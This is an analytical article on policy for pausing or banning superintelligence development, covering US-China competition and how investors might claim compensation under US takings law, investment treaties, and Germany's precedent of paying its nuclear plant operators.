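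The companies' condition for a slowdown keeps them close to the president's position. Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the lead over China, so he supports continued restrictions on selling China advanced chips, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. This makes sense if a lead allows time for caution. But the condition also makes an agreement harder to reach, because the Chinese government would have to limit its companies while the United States still tried to keep them behind.

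The American bill would have the new AI department and the State Department seek international agreements to ban superintelligence, but it would take effect whether or not they were reached. If Amodei is right that the United States leads by six to 12 months, a two-year American pause would leave China ahead for at least a year, assuming Chinese developers could keep up their pace without American models to learn from. A legislator who believes that superintelligence would kill whoever builds it should care less about who is ahead than one who sees it as a weapon.

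By December 2026 the US and Chinese governments had taken only a first step. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, and Amodei praised both in his November essay. The hotline might stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it does not require either government to slow AI development or admit inspectors.

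### What investors could claim in court

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. A law that restricts how owners use their property can also count as a taking, but rarely does. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. The owners in that case had lost the right to build a tower on top of their railway station.

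Claims over even enormous losses have failed this kind of test. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court let Los Angeles forbid brickmaking on land that was worth $800,000 as a brickyard and about $60,000 for anything else. The owner lost 92.5% of the value, slightly more than the capped company in the worked example, and received no compensation. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court allowed a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers and called lost future profits "a slender reed" for a claim. Shareholders whose loss consisted of profits from an unbuilt machine would have the same weak basis for a claim.

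Suppliers would have no stronger claim to compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a valuable contract to buy steel, and the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel and only frustrated the contract, so it owed the buyer nothing. A cloud company whose customer could no longer use a training cluster would be in much the same position.

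Under American law, the strongest claim for compensation would come from a developer forced to hand over a model that was legal until the ban. The Supreme Court ruled in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, that the government must pay when it physically takes goods. The government can confiscate the proceeds or tools of a crime without paying, but a model trained before the ban would be neither. Lawmakers could avoid most of this problem by exempting existing models, as the draft treaty does.

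Many investment treaties also let foreign investors sue a government before an international tribunal for expropriation or unfair treatment. The United States has no such treaty with Japan or the United Arab Emirates, the home countries of SoftBank and MGX, two large investors in OpenAI. It has one with South Korea, home of the telephone company SK Telecom, which bought $100 million of Anthropic shares in 2023. But under that agreement, non-discriminatory rules meant to protect public welfare count as expropriation only in rare circumstances.

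Tribunals have taken a similar view. The Canadian company Methanex claimed about $970 million from the United States after California banned a petrol additive made from its methanol. It lost in 2005 and had to pay the American government's legal costs. The tribunal made one exception, for investors who had received specific commitments from a government that it would not regulate.

### Germany's payment to its nuclear operators

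After ten years of litigation, Germany paid compensation for shutting down its profitable nuclear power industry. In 2002 it had given each plant an allowance of electricity it could generate before closing, which companies could transfer between plants. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. In summer 2011, after the Fukushima accident that March, parliament cancelled the extension, closed eight reactors immediately and set closing dates for the other nine.

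The operators sued. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out, ruling that it was not an expropriation because the state had not acquired the plants. The companies had no right to payment for the cancelled extension, which had been a political gift. But the court found two faults with the phase-out. RWE and Vattenfall could no longer use all the allowances they had received in 2002, and some companies had invested in their plants between the extension and the accident, relying on a law that parliament reversed within months.

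Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, had also brought a €4.7 billion claim under the Energy Charter Treaty, an investment treaty that the German companies could not use. In March 2021 all the operators agreed to drop their cases in return for a total of about €2.4 billion.

| Company | Payment | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million | Unusable allowances |
| RWE | €880 million | Mostly unusable allowances |
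| EnBW | €80 million | Wasted investments |
| E.ON | €42.5 million | Wasted investments |

The government priced the unusable allowances at about €33 per megawatt-hour, so Vattenfall's payment covered roughly 43 million megawatt-hours (€1,425 million ÷ €33.22). The operators recovered about 13% of their total losses, which press estimates had put at around €19 billion. E.ON received about 0.5% of the roughly €8 billion it had wanted, because it could still use its allowances.

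A similar rule would give AI investors little compensation. Suppose a cap lowers a company's value by $1 trillion, and the company owns $30 billion of training equipment that keeps 70% of its value when used to run existing models. Its wasted investment is $9 billion. If it bought half the equipment in reliance on a legal assurance, it could claim $4.5 billion, less than 0.5% of what its shareholders lost.

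The assurance is the part of a compensation claim that governments control. Investors would no doubt cite Trump's promise to encourage superintelligence, but a speech is a much weaker assurance than the statute that German nuclear operators relied on in 2010. A licence to train above a threshold would be closer to that statute, and OpenAI's plan to require permission at each of a series of thresholds might require many such licences. A government that wanted to be able to stop training later without a large bill would have to reserve the right, in each licence, to withdraw it without compensation.
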